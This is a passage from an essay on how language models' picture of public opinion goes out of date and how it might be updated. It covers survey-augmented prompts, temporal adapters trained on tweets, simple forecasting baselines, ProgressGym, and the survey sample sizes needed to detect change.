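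Pettigrew discusses choices that justify themselves, where people would be glad of whichever option they chose. Being glad is then no reason to prefer one option. Similarly, if a liberal assistant and a traditional one would each win over their users, so that 80 percent approved of whichever they had, that approval would be no reason to choose one over the other.

Pettigrew instead proposes comparing how highly each future self would value what it gets, while also giving some weight to the present self's values. One of his examples uses two pills. The first makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and comes with sorbet. The second makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and comes with chocolate. The first is the better choice, although after taking it you would wish you had the chocolate. Applying this to assistants would mean comparing how satisfied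 two publics with different values would be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this without further moral assumptions.

The circularity is real but probably small for now. The rough estimate in an earlier section is that ordinary chatbot use shifts opinion much less in a year than many attitudes shift without AI, so most of the change in today's surveys probably has other causes. Chatbots' share of the change could grow as more people use them for more of their questions. Role-based norms are less exposed to this problem because they aren't based on public opinion, though the people who negotiate them may also use chatbots.

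### Survey answers in the prompt

The quickest way to give a model newer opinions is to put them in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight models with questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They first asked each question on its own, then told the model to answer as a member of a particular country, and then added five real examples of how people in that country had answered survey questions. They ran all three versions in English and in the country's language. The table gives the alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

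| Prompt | China, English | China, Chinese | Germany, English | Germany, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Answer as a member of the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| The same, with five real survey results | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

For China, including the survey results in the prompt in English reduced the average distance from the survey by a quarter, from 0.188 to 0.140. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese reduced it to 0.123, about a third below the starting point. Across ten countries and eight languages, switching to the local language improved the match in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

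The survey results account for only part of the improvement. For Germany, adding them to an English prompt worked no better than telling the model to answer as a German. For GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, the instruction alone raised the score for China from 0.835 to 0.895, and the five survey results raised it only to 0.900. GPT-5 had apparently already learned most of the information in those results.

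The experiment also doesn't show that this method can update an old model, because it wasn't designed to compare old answers with new ones. A direct test would give a model a few results from Wave 8, for Taiwan or Japan, and check whether its estimates on other questions moved from the Wave 7 results toward the new ones. If they didn't, a developer would have to supply a new figure for every question. Naming the year has little effect, as discussed earlier.

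Live retrieval automates the same idea, since an assistant that searches the web adds what it finds to its own prompt. But it can't help with questions that nobody has asked in a country since 2018.

Search results also need interpretation. An assistant that chose the newest page on religion in South Korea could mistake the gap between the census and the polls for a change in opinion. Assistants have little reason to search when giving personal advice, so a developer could instruct them to look up current opinion before predicting how relatives or neighbors are likely to react. Those answers would be slower but better informed.

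### Training on newer surveys and posts

Fine-tuning builds newer opinions into the model. Ramezani and Xu trained a language model on survey data in 2023 and brought its answers closer to people's, according to *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters* (Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues, 2024). Repeated surveys could help more, because a developer could label each example with its year. A model trained on Taiwan's figures for 2012, 2018 and 2025 together would have a trend to learn from instead of a single year's result.

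As earlier sections showed, fine-tuning on opinion answers can exaggerate the majority's lead, and a model can learn to state a new year while still using verb tenses that imply an old one. A model fine-tuned on the 2025 poll might likewise give the new figure but still write a wedding speech suited to the Taiwan of 2018. A fair test would therefore have to include tasks that don't look like survey questions.

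Ahnert and colleagues trained on ordinary posts instead of survey data. They collected 13.6 million tweets from 21,576 British Twitter users and divided those from November 2019 to June 2020 into 35 weekly sets. For each week they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to Llama 3 8B, whose original weights stayed frozen. This required training less than 1 percent as many weights as full fine-tuning. Each adapter took about 20 minutes to train on two high-end chips.

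The researchers then switched on one adapter at a time and asked the model a question from the pollster YouGov about how people had felt in the past week. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to answers such as "happy" and "scared" with YouGov's weekly results. For several emotions, including fear, sadness, happiness, frustration and boredom, the two series rose and fell together. Fear peaked in both when Britain announced its first lockdown in March 2020.

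Other emotions matched the survey weakly or not at all, and "optimistic" moved in the opposite direction. A separate program that classified the emotion in each tweet made the same mistake, so the cause is probably how people write on Twitter, not the adapters. The method also tracked some of the survey answers about the health service, the prime minister and the government, though two of these three topics had only nine monthly readings to compare.

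This is the most direct evidence that dated text can shift a model's answers in step with the public's, but it falls far short of measuring values in Asia. A model's answers could correlate perfectly with the public's and still be 20 points too low, because correlation only measures whether the two move together. The lockdown was also a huge shock, and a shift of one point per year in views on divorce would be much harder to find in a few months of posts. In every country, the people who post also differ from the population as a whole.

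### Forecasting the next survey

A developer could also estimate how opinion has moved since the last survey. Any forecasting method, including a language model, should be more accurate than two simple rules. One repeats the latest result, and the other extends the line through the last two results. The table applies both rules to series from earlier sections, using only the results available before each forecast year.

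| Series | Forecast years | Average error, no change (points) | Average error, straight line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean census, has a religion | 2005, 2015, 2025 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Taiwanese government survey, supports same-sex marriage | 2021–2025 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Singapore, no religion | 2025 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Neither rule is clearly more accurate. The straight-line forecast was almost exactly right for South Korea in 2025 but, as an earlier section showed, would have been far off in 2015. In Taiwan it overshot whenever a year of little change followed a jump. Nine forecasts are too few to rank the rules, but they give an idea of the error a better method would have to improve on.

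A language model might do better than a straight-line projection because it can draw on news of a court ruling or an opposition campaign. Researchers would have to test this with results published after the model's training cutoff, since the answer might otherwise be in its training data. South Korea's 2025 census results on religion are recent enough for such a test.

ProgressGym tested forecasting over a much longer period. Qiu and colleagues trained models on text from each of nine centuries and used them as stand-ins for people of the time. They then aligned another model one century at a time. The plain method matched it to each century's preferences in turn, while the forecasting methods matched it to preferences projected one or two centuries ahead. The team scored the results on 19 dimensions of value, using 5,104 questions.

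With direct preference optimization, a common post-training technique, the plain method was slightly better even at predicting later values. It scored 31.7, compared with 31.3 for the one-century projection and 30.1 for the two-century one. With an older technique that first trains a separate model to score answers, the two-century projection did best, but its score of 29.5 was below every result from direct preference optimization.

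In a third task, where the aligned model also influenced the simulated people, the two-century projection did slightly better than the best plain method, scoring 39.0 against 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. They also report that the historical models reflect the value trends of their centuries only to a limited extent. This weakens any conclusion about which method predicts moral change.

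Research on this problem is at an early stage. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment methods, lists change over time as one of the field's three core challenges. It describes adaptation to changing values using the formal setup from ProgressGym, in which an AI system sees only noisy signs of the public's hidden values and its score depends on the whole course of events.

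### What developers disclose and what surveys would need to provide

Developers publish training cutoffs and, in some cases, the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec and Anthropic's are in its constitution, and both companies have revised them. Written rules fit the role-based target well, because a company can change them without waiting for new training text and outsiders can compare the versions. The rules don't show how old a model's information about Thai or Indonesian opinion is.

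The opinions a model follows also depend on the people who rate its answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2022 paper on training GPT-3 with human feedback, which describes aligning the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". It would be useful for developers to disclose which countries their raters came from and what year they did the work. With each release, developers could also publish how the model's estimates compare with the latest national surveys on a fixed list of questions.

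That requires surveys frequent and large enough to detect change. For an answer that about half the population gives, the smallest difference between two surveys of equal size that stands out from sampling error is roughly:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ number of respondents in each survey)

With 1,000 respondents per survey, this comes to 4.4 percentage points. The table applies this figure to the slow, medium and fast rates used earlier.

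| Rate of change (points per year) | Years before two surveys of 1,000 people show a change | Respondents needed to see it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 1.9 million |
| 0.9 | 5 | 24,000 |
| 2.4 | 2 | 3,300 |

These are minimum figures, because telephone and web surveys with low response rates have larger errors than the formula allows for. A yearly poll of 1,000 people is therefore reasonable for a fast-moving question such as same-sex marriage in Taiwan. The World Values Survey's five-year interval suits attitudes that change by about a point per year. Measuring those every year takes pooled samples like Hankook Research's, which exceed 20,000 people annually. Yearly polls on belief in Buddhas in Japan would not be worth the money.

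Frequent surveys don't help if the method keeps changing. A pollster that moves from face-to-face interviews to telephone or web needs to run both methods side by side at least once to separate the effect of the switch from a change in opinion. Results also need to come out quickly, since developers will have retired many of today's models before the International Social Survey Programme releases its next religion data.

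Coverage is the hardest part, as the provisional Wave 8 file still lacks China and India, among others. Part of each sample should be a panel whose members also report how they use chatbots, for the reasons given in the previous section. Survey teams could also withhold a few results until researchers have tested current models on them. Otherwise, a model that had memorized the published tables would look up to date.
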